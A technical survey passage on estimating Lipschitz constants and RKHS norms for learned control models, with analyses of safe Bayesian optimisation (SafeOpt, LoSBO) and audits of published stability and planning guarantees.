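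In the control example, a model predictive controller for a chemical reactor solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which can take too long. An engineer can replace it with a faster interpolant, provided the two differ by at most 0.0051. The method fits best here because the unknown function is the controller, which software can evaluate exactly at any state without risk to the reactor.

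Wenzel and colleagues got the norm estimate of 45.96 mentioned earlier using a Matérn 0 kernel with a length scale of 0.2. The estimate passed their check on a 100-by-100 grid, but that check is weak, and Algorithm 1, which they used to compute the estimate, is not designed to produce an upper bound.

A physical plant rarely allows such dense, noise-free sampling. Wenzel and colleagues say that the method is so far practical only in low dimensions. A six-dimensional grid with 81 points along each axis requires 2.8 × 10¹¹ samples, which would take about 90 years to collect at 100 measurements a second.

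### Simulating functions that fit the data

Another approach estimates B from random functions that a computer generates. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, use it to tune controllers safely with few noisy experiments. Their unknown functions are the reward and safety constraints as a function of the controller's settings. The algorithm generates q random members of the RKHS that fit the existing readings, computes their norms and accepts B only if

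B ≥ average norm + R√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)),

where R is the range that the random norms can cover. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, the right-hand side exceeds the true average norm with probability at least 1 − δ.

The only link to the plant is a separate premise that its norm is no larger than this true average. The probability 1 − δ refers to the computer's random draws. With enough computing time, the engineer can make δ negligible and estimate the average almost exactly, but this adds no evidence for the premise.

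A short calculation shows how much the average depends on the user's settings. Each random function is a weighted sum of N̂ kernels. The readings fix N of the weights, and the algorithm draws the others uniformly between −a and a, with their centres spread at random over the domain. Subtracting the interpolant s from such a function leaves a weighted sum of kernel residuals. The random weights average zero and have mean square a²/3, so with exact readings the average squared norm is

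‖s‖² + (N̂ − N)(a²/3) × (average of P² over the domain).

The second term contains the sample locations, the kernel and two numbers the user picked. The measured values appear only in ‖s‖². With the pendulum's periodic kernel, 16 evenly spaced angles, N̂ = 500 and a = 1, the second term is about 0.00001, so practically every random function has norm 15.2. The plant with the ripple sin 8θ from the earlier example gives the same readings, but its norm is about 3,700.

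Tokmak and colleagues note that their premise can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, there are few samples and *a* is too small. For a function with norm 1, their threshold for *B* was 5.71 with five samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. In another experiment, they deliberately set *a* to 0.04 for a function with norm 2. The algorithm stayed safe because it also uses a neural network, trained on artificial functions, to predict the norm. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee adds little in such a case.

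Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a high percentile. They generate m = 1,000 functions, sort the norms and discard the r largest, where r is the largest number that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀^r (m choose i) γ^i (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ.

With γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, r is about 78, so roughly the 78 largest simulated norms are discarded. B is the largest remaining norm or the neural network's prediction, whichever is larger. With 99 per cent confidence over the random functions, the probability that the plant's norm exceeds B is then at most 10 per cent. This assumes that the plant's norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the 1,000 simulated norms.

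This premise treats the plant as random, so the guarantee has the same limits as a Gaussian-process prior when the engineer has only one machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They argue that the premise is less restrictive than guessing B in advance, because the estimate responds to data. In their numerical test, the method underestimated the norm for two of 200 functions, well within the permitted 10 per cent. The test functions were random sums of kernels, so the test provides little evidence about machines that do not resemble such sums.

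Tokmak and colleagues also claim that the same 90 per cent holds jointly for all rounds of an experiment, but their premise does not support this, because their proof keeps the smallest B found so far. Suppose the norm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, which gives a 90 per cent limit of 9. If new data reveal whether the norm is below or above 5, the new limit is 4.5 or 9.5. Keeping the smaller of the old and new limits gives 4.5 or 9, which the norm exceeds with probability 15 per cent. An engineer who updates B repeatedly should therefore divide the permitted failure probability among the rounds.

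### Premises that make the constant estimable

Some premises do turn a sampled lower limit into a proven upper one. A limit on curvature is the simplest. In one dimension, suppose the second derivative never exceeds M in size and neighbouring samples are a distance t apart. Somewhere between two of them, the plant reaches its steepest slope L_f. Within that gap, the slope falls below L_f by at most M times the distance from the steepest point, which averages at most t/2. The sampled slope across the gap is therefore at least L_f − ½Mt. If S is the steepest sampled slope,

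L_f ≤ S + ½Mt.

For the pendulum's gravity term, M is 9.81, and 64 angles give a limit of 10.3.

If each reading can be wrong by w, the slope measured between samples t apart can be wrong by another 2w/t, so closer samples eventually make the limit worse. The total allowance is smallest at t = 2√(w/M), where it equals 2√(wM). For the pendulum with w = 0.01, this minimum is 0.63, at a spacing of 0.064 radians. Averaging can reduce the allowance if the noise is random.

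Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, study how many samples are needed to estimate L. They prove lower bounds on that number, with and without noise, and propose LCLS, an algorithm that estimates L by least-squares regression. LCLS has finite-sample guarantees, and the number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate both without noise and with Gaussian noise. These guarantees also rest on what Huang and colleagues describe as mild assumptions about the function.

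An engineer who already knows M may have little use for L_f, because the curvature formula ε = e + ½Mh² gives a better error bound directly. A weaker premise limits only the ratio of curvature to slope:

largest curvature ≤ τ × largest slope.

Replacing M with τL_f in the previous inequality and solving for L_f gives

L_f ≤ S / (1 − ½τt), provided that τt < 2.

For the gravity term, τ = 1 for any rod length and strength of gravity, so the engineer can justify the ratio without knowing the size of the acceleration. With 64 angles, τ = 1 gives a limit of 10.3, and a more cautious τ = 2 gives 10.9.

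Hickernell and co-authors recommend premises of this kind under the motto "cones, not balls". A ball contains the functions whose norm is at most B, so doubling a function can take it outside, whereas a cone contains every multiple of each of its members. With a cone, an algorithm can therefore measure the function's scale from the data and determine when it has enough samples.

The condition on the ratio limits how narrow a steep feature can be. The notched pendulum violates this condition for every τ because its slope jumps at the edges of the notch. If a designer rounded those edges, τ would have to be at least 78. The samples would then have to be less than 0.0256 radians apart, and at least three of them would land in the notch.

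A similar ratio can bound the RKHS norm. Suppose that f(x) = ∫k(x, z)v(z)dz for some function v, which makes f smoother than a typical member of the space. Let ‖v‖₂ and ‖P‖₂ be the square roots of the integrals of v² and P² over D. The reproducing property gives ‖f − s‖² = ∫(f − s)v dz, and |f − s| is at most P‖f − s‖ at every point, so ‖f − s‖ ≤ ‖P‖₂‖v‖₂. If the engineer can also assume that ‖v‖₂ ≤ τ‖f‖, then

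‖f‖ ≤ ‖s‖ / √(1 − τ²‖P‖₂²), provided that τ‖P‖₂ < 1.

With eight angles and the periodic kernel, ‖P‖₂ is at most 0.134. The gravity term has a ratio of 0.87, so τ = 1 is valid and gives B = 15.4, close to the true value of 15.2. Adding the ripple sin 8θ with amplitude 1 would raise the ratio to about 2,000, so τ = 1 excludes a plant with that ripple.

Giné and Nickl assume self-similarity to build confidence bands when a function's smoothness is unknown. When a function with smoothness α is approximated at finer and finer resolutions, with the scale halved each time, the error after j halvings is at most a constant times 2^(−jα). Under self-similarity, the error is also at least a smaller constant times 2^(−jα) from some resolution onwards. The function then cannot look smoother at those scales than it is, so α can be inferred from how fast the observed error shrinks.

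For a finite data set, the engineer has to know the resolution at which this pattern begins and the constants involved. The notched pendulum can satisfy the condition too, but only from a resolution fine enough to reveal the notch. Extrapolating an RKHS norm needs a comparable premise. Suppose that, from the current resolution onwards, each refinement adds at most q times as much squared norm as the one before, with q < 1. If sₙ is the latest interpolant and sₙ₋₁ the previous one, then

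‖f‖² ≤ ‖sₙ‖² + (q/(1 − q))(‖sₙ‖² − ‖sₙ₋₁‖²).

For the squared norms 16, 18 and 19, q = 0.5 gives a limit of 20 and q = 0.6 gives 20.5. Once the engineer has justified q, the resulting limit is proven, unlike one obtained by fitting a curve.

| Estimator | Premise that replaces the known constant | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope times r (Strongin) | L_f is at most r times the steepest sampled slope | Upper bound on L_f if the premise holds |
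| Lazily adapted constant (Calliess and co-authors) | L_f is finite and the samples become dense | Predictions converge; no error bound for a finite data set |
| Adaptive sampling (*Stochastic Sample Approximations*) | The sampling rule eventually finds the steepest changes | Estimate converges with unlimited data |
| Reverse Weibull fit (Knuth and colleagues) | Batch maxima already follow their limiting distribution | Large enough with probability ρ, as the batch size goes to infinity |
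| Density of slopes (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | The data cover the steepest region and steep slopes are common enough to register | High probability under those conditions |
| LCLS (Huang and colleagues) | Mild assumptions on the function and noise | Finite-sample guarantee with the best possible rate |
| Steepest slope plus ½Mt | Curvature is at most M | Upper bound on L_f |
| Steepest slope divided by 1 − ½τt | Curvature is at most τ times the largest slope | Upper bound on L_f |
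| Norm extrapolation, Algorithms 1 and 2 (Wenzel and colleagues) | Extra smoothness, and samples dense enough to show the final trend | Exact theory in the limit; heuristic for finite samples |
| Average of simulated norms (Tokmak and colleagues (2024)) | The plant's norm is at most the average simulated norm | Probability 1 − δ over the simulations |
| Percentile of simulated norms (Tokmak and colleagues (2025)) | The plant's norm is a draw from the simulated distribution | Probability 1 − γ over plants, with confidence 1 − κ over the simulations |
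| Interpolant norm with a smoothness ratio | ‖v‖₂ is at most τ times the plant's norm | Upper bound on B |
| Interpolant norm with shrinking increments | Each refinement adds at most q times the previous increase | Upper bound on B |

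## What happens when the constant or the kernel is wrong

If an engineer assumes a Lipschitz constant L for the plant but the correct constant is cL, with c > 1, the engineer will report a bound of e + (L + L_g)h instead of the valid bound, e + (cL + L_g)h. The true worst-case error can therefore exceed the reported bound by up to (c − 1)Lh. The engineer cannot detect this from the calculation, because it does not involve c.

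For the pendulum with 2,624 samples and both constants set to 10, the reported bound is 1.41. If a rubber stop between two sampled angles makes the acceleration change at 1,000 per radian, c is 100 and the valid bound is about 71.

The bound can hold even when the constant is wrong. Suppose dry friction in the pivot adds 0.1 to the acceleration when ω is negative and subtracts 0.1 when it is positive. The acceleration then jumps at ω = 0, so no finite L is correct. On the grid of 41 velocities, friction adds a slope of only 1 between neighbouring readings, so L = 10 passes the consistency test. The reported bound of 1.41 still holds because the jump is small compared with the allowance for gravity. But at a velocity spacing of 0.005, friction alone produces a slope of 20 between neighbours, so L = 10 fails the test. An engineer who keeps raising L to match the steepest slope will have to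 double it each time the spacing halves, so Lh stays at about 0.07 instead of shrinking, which is a useful sign of a jump.

A tighter bound leaves less margin for error when its premise is false. Adding the ripple sin 8θ to the gravity term leaves its 16 samples unchanged, because the ripple is zero at every sampled angle. With the periodic kernel and B = 20, the reported bound is 0.004, but the ripple makes the true error about 1. The Lipschitz premise is also false, since the steepest slope is now about 18 instead of 10, but the bound of 2.0 from the Lipschitz envelopes still covers the error.

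### Unsafe runs in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong norm in their 2024 study of safe Bayesian optimisation. They tested SafeOpt, which tunes a machine by trying one setting at a time and treats a new setting as safe only if a lower bound on its reward is above a safety threshold. That lower bound comes from the band βσ(x) around a Gaussian-process model, where the formula for β should include the norm of the reward function. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation used a heuristic instead, such as a constant β of 2, 3 or 4.

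They first checked how often a band with β = 2 misses part of the function. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings for each. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed on most data sets for some functions and on very few for others.

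According to the paper, the inputs came from the interval [0, 1], although the check covered the whole domain. If that is not a misprint, three-quarters of the domain had no data. Far from the data, a band with β = 2 extends only from −2 to 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10. Some of the failures may therefore come from extrapolation rather than from gaps between samples.

A band can miss the function somewhere without causing an unsafe experiment. To find out how often a miss does cause one, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the domain was unsafe. They allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent for the versions that use a norm. Performance in the table is the reward reached, measured from the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible. The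 last row is for a different algorithm, explained later in this section.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
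| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting when β was 2. When the assumed norm was 2.5, a quarter of the correct value, 1,338 runs did, about 13 times the roughly 100 that the guarantee allows. The guarantee applies to each function separately, so the average of 0.859 per cent over all functions does not satisfy it.

The 2025 version by Fiedler and colleagues presents the same results to control engineers. In control applications, each trial runs a controller on the physical plant, and an unsafe setting can make the plant unstable. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot be made reliably safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm that cannot be derived from engineering knowledge.

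Tokmak and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a function of norm 5. With an assumed norm of 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, while with an assumed norm of 25 it stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the available trials. In simulated robot tasks, a small assumed norm often led to failures, including crashes of a lunar lander, and a large one mostly made the algorithm explore too little or stop early.

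### A kernel that is too smooth

No value of B is correct if the plant lies outside the kernel's space. For example, the function |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 has a kink, like the one where a rod first touches a rubber stop. In the table from Wenzel and colleagues, its norm is 1.5275 under the exponential kernel (Matérn 0) but infinite under the next smoother kernel, Matérn 1, because functions in that space must have a square-integrable second derivative.

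Suppose the engineer chooses the Matérn 1 kernel, (1 + |x − x′|) exp(−|x − x′|), and assumes B = 10. The samples are exact and evenly spaced, with one at the kink. The figures below are approximate and are for the point midway between the kink and the next sample.

| Samples | Norm of the interpolant | Reported bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.6 | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| 101 | 9.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |
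| 121 | 10.4 | none, since the data refute B = 10 | 0.0026 |

The bound's premise is false, but the bound still holds with 21 samples. It fails with 101 samples, while the data are still consistent with B. The squared norm of the interpolant grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so with a larger B it takes more samples for the bound to fail and for the data to rule out B.

Squared-exponential kernels are more restrictive still, since their spaces contain only analytic functions. The values of an analytic function on any interval determine it everywhere, so a function that is zero on an interval is zero on the whole line. The space therefore excludes the response of a valve that has no effect until it is 5 per cent open, and the torque curve of a clutch that transmits no torque until its plates touch.

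The functions in many RKHSs come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, so Tokmak and colleagues call membership of the RKHS "in general, non-restricting". But the error bound also depends on the norm of the nearby function, which grows as the approximation improves. In the table, the interpolant with norm 4.6 stays within about 0.02 of |x|, and the one with norm 9.5 stays within 0.004. In their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues describe the richness of the space as a mild requirement and membership of the plant as a much stricter one.

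### A length scale that is too long

An engineer can pick the right family of kernels but the wrong length scale. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues showed that their high-probability band stays valid for a plant from a different RKHS if the RKHS of the engineer's kernel contains the plant's RKHS and gives no function a larger norm than it has in the plant's RKHS. They conclude that, for squared-exponential kernels, the band stays valid without any change when the chosen length scale is too short.

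That conclusion needs a correction. A shorter length scale does give a larger space, but it can also raise the norm, by a factor of up to

(γ_true/γ)^(d/2),

where γ is the length scale in use and d the number of dimensions. For example, exp(−x²) has norm 1 on the whole line when γ = 1, but norm 1.23 when γ = 0.5. The engineer therefore has to multiply B by this factor. In six dimensions, halving the length scale can raise the norm eightfold. A shorter length scale also makes σ larger between samples, which often compensates. In a one-dimensional test by Fiedler and colleagues, with a length scale of 0.2 where 0.5 was correct, the uncorrected band contained every function in every repetition.

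Choosing too long a length scale is more dangerous than choosing one that is too short. Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale of 0.5 where 0.2 was correct. They tested 50 functions, with 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy readings for each. At permitted failure rates of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, the band failed more often than permitted for 2, 6, 12 and 13 of the functions, respectively. The wrong kernel also reduced the scaling factor, for example from 4.20 to 3.88 at the 10 per cent level, which narrowed the band when it should have been wider.

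The failures appeared only when Fiedler and colleagues built the test functions from an orthonormal basis of the space. When they used random sums of kernels, a common way to generate test functions, no function left the band more often than allowed. A simulation can therefore make a faulty bound look sound if its test functions are too easy.

The paper also derives a wider band for cases where the two kernels never differ by more than a known amount. This band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. The functions plotted in the paper have norm 2, so they always stay between −2 and 2, a range of width 4.

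Capone and colleagues warn that tuning on scarce data can make the length scale too long. If the readings miss the notch in the pendulum's pivot, they look like samples of a smooth curve, and tuning on them tends to produce a long length scale. The band is then narrow at the notch, where the model is most wrong.

One of the 2024 experiments uses Matérn kernels with a length scale four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe settings in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the rate for the worst function cannot be below the average. Both are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

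### What theory still gives outside the RKHS

Interpolation does not break down as soon as the plant leaves the space. Narcowich, Ward and Wendland proved error estimates for plants that are rougher than the kernel assumes, and Ehring, Vogel and Haasdonk (2025), in *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation*, restate them. The results cover Sobolev kernels, a class that includes the Matérn family. Suppose that the plant has r square-integrable derivatives, where r can be a fraction but must be large enough compared with d/2. Then the interpolant's error is at most

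C · h^(r − d/2) · ‖f‖_r,

where ‖f‖_r is the plant's norm in the rougher space of functions with r such derivatives.

For |x|, r can be any number below 1.5, so the error should shrink almost in proportion to h. This matches the example, where using five times as many intervals reduced the error from 0.016 to 0.0032. But an engineer could not have calculated either error from the formula, because the theorem guarantees that the constant C exists without giving its value. C depends on the domain, the kernel, the smoothness r and the mesh ratio, which compares the largest gap with the distance between the closest samples.

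The formula also contains ‖f‖_r, which, like B, cannot be determined from the samples. An engineer who knows that norm can switch to a kernel whose space matches the plant's smoothness and use the power function to compute a numerical error bound.

Ehring and colleagues prove that, on an interval, the interpolants for certain Sobolev kernels converge to any plant that is merely continuous if the samples are spread evenly enough. They add that no general rate should be expected. They also cite a method that shrinks the length scale with h and bounds the error by an unspecified constant times h, multiplied by a norm that limits the plant's values and slopes. If a slope limit L_f is known, the Lipschitz envelopes already guarantee an error of at most L_f·h, without the unspecified constant.

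One approach does lead to a number. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the plant lies within a distance ζ of some function with RKHS norm at most B. Each reading of the plant then differs from a reading of that function by at most ζ. The model is a weighted sum of the readings with weights αᵢ, so t readings can shift it by at most ζ√t times √(Σαᵢ²). Since λΣαᵢ² is never larger than σ_λ(x)², the shift is at most ζ√(t/λ)·σ_λ(x). Adding ζ for the distance between the plant and the nearby function gives

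|f(x) − μ_λ(x)| ≤ ζ + (β + ζ√(t/λ)) σ_λ(x).

For the pendulum with dry friction of size 0.1, ζ can be 0.1 if the frictionless part satisfies the norm bound. With 100 readings and λ = 0.01, the correction adds 10 to the scaling factor β. With 10,000 readings it adds 100, although σ_λ(x) will usually be smaller with that many readings.

The engineer has to know ζ, which is another assumption about the plant. Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that works without ζ, but it guarantees only a limit on the total reward lost over many trials compared with always using the best setting. Its confidence bands may be wrong, so Bogunovic and Krause call them "hallucinated". Fiedler and colleagues reject such methods for safety-critical tuning because the methods may try unsafe settings.

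### The cost of overestimating

A very large constant makes the bound valid, but the bound may then be too wide to prove anything. In the table of SafeOpt runs, doubling the norm from its correct value increased the share of runs that never started, from 30 to 68 per cent. In those runs, the band at the known safe setting was so wide that the algorithm could not show that any other useful setting was safe. A Lyapunov proof can fail for the same reason. It requires the model's energy to fall faster than Mε, which is impossible if ε is large enough, even when the plant is stable.

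More samples can restore the margin, but how many are needed depends on the regularity assumption. If the engineer doubles L_f + L_g, keeping the same error bound requires halving the fill distance, which takes 64 times as many samples in six dimensions.

With a smooth kernel and exact readings, overestimating B can require far fewer extra measurements. For the pendulum's gravity term at 16 angles, raising B from 20 to 200 widens the error bound from 0.004 to 0.06. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 12 angles with B = 20, and 16 are enough with B = 200. A few more angles offset the tenfold overestimate because the power function falls quickly as angles are added.

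But even a tenfold allowance may be too small. Covering the ripple sin 8θ with an amplitude of 1 requires a B of about 3,700, which makes the 16-angle bound about 1.1. The SafeOpt runs also had only 20 noisy trials and began from one or two safe settings. So little data leaves σ large over most of the domain, and the full factor B widens the band there.

A single rough region can also cause overestimation by setting the norm for the whole domain. Tokmak and colleagues reduce this effect by computing separate norms on small cubes around the settings already tried. Restricting a function to a smaller region never increases its norm, and the roughest behaviour often lies in unsafe regions that the algorithm should avoid anyway. Their guarantee for the estimated norm must then hold in each cube separately.

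### Relying only on a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues propose removing B from the safety check altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L for the reward function f and a limit w on the measurement noise. Let T be the safety threshold and suppose that the reading at a safe setting xᵢ is yᵢ. LoSBO then adds to the safe set every setting x with

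yᵢ − w − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ T.

The noise limit gives f(xᵢ) ≥ yᵢ − w, and the Lipschitz condition gives f(x) ≥ f(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖. Together they give f(x) ≥ yᵢ − w − L‖x − xᵢ‖. The rule adds a setting x only when this lower bound is at least T, so f(x) ≥ T for every setting it adds. The initial settings are safe by assumption, and the algorithm tries only settings in the safe set, so every trial is safe. The lower bound is one term of the lower envelope that Milanese and Novara use.

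This guarantee is deterministic and does not involve the kernel. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong length scale or norm can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. The engineer can also adjust β during the experiment. In the simulations, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs and reached 90.90 per cent of the best possible reward, compared with 82.45 per cent for SafeOpt with the correct norm.

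The same separation works for a model error bound. The engineer can fit a kernel model or a neural network in any convenient way and compute its worst-case error from the Lipschitz envelopes. However, the Lipschitz premise requires many samples to cover a whole domain. For the pendulum, it required 315 angles, compared with 12 under the kernel premise. LoSBO largely avoids this problem because it needs to certify only settings near those it has already tried.

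SafeOpt's proof that it eventually finds the best safely reachable setting does not carry over to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions. At a safe setting with a reward close to T, noise can also push the reading below the threshold and trigger a needless emergency stop. Using 2w in place of w avoids this but makes the search more cautious. Fiedler and colleagues used 2w in their simulations but leave the choice to the engineer.

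In their simulations, Fiedler and colleagues set L to 1.1 times the steepest slope of each test function, computed on a fine grid, so they did not test what happens when L is wrong. An engineer cannot compute that slope for an unknown plant. Suppose the engineer assumes L = 2, and a reading is 1 above the threshold after subtracting the noise limit. LoSBO then treats everything within a distance of 0.5 as safe. If the correct constant is 6, the reward can fall below the threshold at a distance of just over 0.17.

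Tokmak and colleagues' main objection is that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial as estimating RKHS norms". They are right about estimation from samples, which give only a lower limit on both L and the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues add that the trials needed to estimate L would already have to be safe. They argue for L because it has a physical meaning: it limits how fast a quantity can change, so engineers can judge it from what they know about the machine.

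That argument works better for a plant's dynamics than for a controller's reward, as an example from Tokmak and colleagues shows. A system's state starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by a, which depends on the controller. After 100,000 steps, the state is about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. If the reward is minus the final distance from zero, its Lipschitz constant with respect to a is therefore at least 100 million, while the one-step map from state to state has a constant of about 1.

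## Auditing published guarantees

A published guarantee usually ends in one inequality, which a reader can judge by tracing where each number came from. The audit has four steps.

1. List every constant in the final inequality, including those hidden inside others. An error bound ε, for example, contains L_f.
2. Mark each constant as computed (from the model or the samples), derived from physics, estimated from samples, or assumed.
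3. Check that all the constants refer to the same domain, the same norm and the same units.
4. Calculate how wrong each estimated or assumed constant can be before the guarantee fails.

For a Lyapunov proof, the last step is simple algebra. The proof needs a verified decrease margin β larger than Mε, where M bounds the gradient of the Lyapunov function. With the Lipschitz formula for ε, the condition is

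L_f·h + e + L_g·h < β/M,

so the proof holds for any plant with

L_f < (β/M − e)/h − L_g.

If β/M is 2 for the pendulum grid with h = 0.0706, e = 0 and L_g = 10, the proof holds for any L_f below 18.3, although the engineer assumed only 10. The rod can therefore be as short as about 0.54 metres. The notch in the pivot has a constant of about 1,581, far above the limit of 18.3.

Sullivan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis whenever the Lipschitz constants are in doubt. It identifies the constants that strongly affect the result and deserve more research. The engineer can accept the others with relatively little risk, and some may have no influence at all. Sullivan and colleagues also warn that their bounds on failure probability can jump as a constant changes, so testing a slightly larger value may not reveal the problem. The tolerance formula avoids this by giving the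 exact point of failure.

### A neural stability proof from 2022

Zhou and colleagues train one network to model the vector field and another to supply a controller and a Lyapunov function. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas over the real numbers, then verifies the margin β. The solver and the networks' weights provide β, M and L_g, and the samples provide e. The constant L_f comes from the Jacobian of the true equations, which are available because the plants are simulated.

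| Example | L_f used in the proof | Proof holds for L_f up to about | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle following a path | 45 | 47.7 | 6% |
| Inverted pendulum | 33.214 | 50.5 | 52% |

A third example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. Its sample error is 0.0085, so β/M has to exceed 0.0085 no matter how closely the samples are spaced.

The pendulum's constant is easy to check. For a rod of 0.5 metres, a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.1, the acceleration has a slope of at most 19.62 in the angle, 2.67 in the velocity and 26.67 in the motor torque. The constant is the square root of the sum of their squares, 33.214. The physical derivation is legitimate, but it requires exact parameters for a system that the paper's title calls unknown. If the other constants stayed the same, the proof would also cover a rod of 0.4 metres,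 whose constant is 48.5, but not a rod of 0.39 metres, whose constant is 50.7.

The fill distance h is a bigger concern. Both examples have three dimensions, two for the state and one for the input. By a volume estimate, covering these domains at the stated fill distances would take trillions of samples, and Zhou and colleagues give no sample counts for either example. The unicycle proof fails if h is 6 per cent larger than stated, because h multiplies both Lipschitz constants. The proof also tolerates an error of only 2.7 in L_g, so the earlier doubt about which version of LipSDP Zhou and colleagues used matters here too.

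*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) shows why the third step of the audit is necessary. It lists a constant of 62.171 for a unicycle path-following benchmark, well above 47.7. This does not refute the 2022 proof, because the 2025 constant comes from the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm and is often larger. The benchmark also has only two variables, which suggests that its dynamics already include the controller.

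Including the controller changes the constant. Zhou, Wu and colleagues show in their work on platoons that a plant with constant L_f and a controller with constant L_π together have a constant of at most L_f(1 + L_π). Combining the changes in state and input by Pythagoras' theorem instead of adding them tightens this bound to L_f√(1 + L_π²). An auditor who compares a constant for the plant alone with one for the plant and controller together may wrongly conclude that they contradict each other.

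### A planner with estimated constants

Knuth and colleagues tested their 2020 planner on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a simulated Kuka robot arm with seven joints. The planner's main constant, L_(f−g), comes from the extreme-value estimator. The planner keeps to regions near the training data and checks that a feedback controller can return the model to the planned path in one step. The baseline planner uses a learned model without these checks. To give the baseline an advantage, Knuth and colleagues also trained a model for it on the full data set and counted the better result.

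| System | Estimated L_(f−g) | ε | Worst tracking error | Baseline, average of each run's largest error | Baseline, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.008 | 10.59 | 153.26 |
| Kuka arm, no obstacles | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 1.265 |
| Kuka arm, obstacles | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 | – | – |

The paper's text gives 0.011 as the quadrotor's worst error, but both figures are far below ε. With obstacles, the quadrotor never collided in 500 runs and the arm never collided in 20. Both robots collided when following the baseline's plans, and the arm hit the table. Feedback made the baseline's tracking worse on the quadrotor because the controller relied on a model that was badly wrong away from the data.

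These results are strong evidence for staying near the data, but weaker evidence that the estimated constants are large enough. Under one-step feedback, the tracking error equals the model's error at the state just visited, so each run tests ε directly at new points. For the arm with obstacles, the worst error in only 20 runs reached 96 per cent of ε. The bound held, but even a modest underestimate of L_(f−g) could matter there. The arm's collision check can also miss an obstacle because it tests random positions within ε of the plan.

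The stated probability that all three of the planner's constants are large enough is ρ³, or about 0.93. For both robots, one of these constants is exactly 1, because it belongs to the function that returns the current state unchanged. The engineer therefore needs to estimate only the other two, and the same reasoning gives a probability of ρ², or about 0.95.

The sampling is harder to defend because the estimator requires independent random samples. The quadrotor's training data come from a Halton sequence, a deterministic pattern that spreads points evenly, and the arm's data come from continuous expert trajectories and perturbations around them. The arm's first model used 2,475 points for training and 275 for the estimate. If both sets came from the same recordings, as the stated total of 2,750 suggests, the 275 points are not independent samples of the domain. They also have to represent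 a 14-dimensional space, with seven dimensions for the joints and seven for the controls.

The paper does not give h and e separately for the robots, so a reader cannot calculate the exact tolerance. But since ε = e + L_(f−g)h, the quadrotor's h is at most 0.134/0.216 = 0.62. If the true L_(f−g) were twice the estimate, the valid error bound would be at most 0.268. The plans would remain safe if they stayed at least that far from every obstacle and still passed the planner's other checks.

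### A valid bound that is too large to help

In their 2024 paper, Wei and colleagues estimate L_f from finite differences of the data, assuming the samples are dense enough. Their plants are simulated, so the estimates can be checked against the equations. The estimate of 2.01 for the linear system is correct. The estimate of 1.65 for the Van der Pol oscillator is safe because it exceeds the correct value of 1.26. The estimate of 0.59 for the friction term of the two-link arm agrees with the value of 0.587 from the textbook inertia matrix.

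That last constant depends on the friction model. Wei and colleagues replace the jump in dry friction with the smooth function tanh(10q̇), where q̇ is the joint velocity. With tanh(100q̇), which is closer to a jump, the constant would be about 2.35, and the arm's error bound could rise from 0.83 to as much as 1.3. An engineer applying the bound to a real arm would have to justify the steepness of this curve.

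A more serious problem, which is also simpler to check, is that the trained network's guaranteed error of 0.83 is far larger than the friction term it predicts. Friction is zero when the arm is at rest, and each joint velocity in the domain is at most 0.1. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.59, the friction term can therefore never exceed 0.59 × 0.141 = 0.083. A model that always predicts zero would have a guaranteed error of at most 0.083, a tenth of the network's. An audit should therefore compare ε with the size of the function itself, because a valid bound can still be too loose to be useful.

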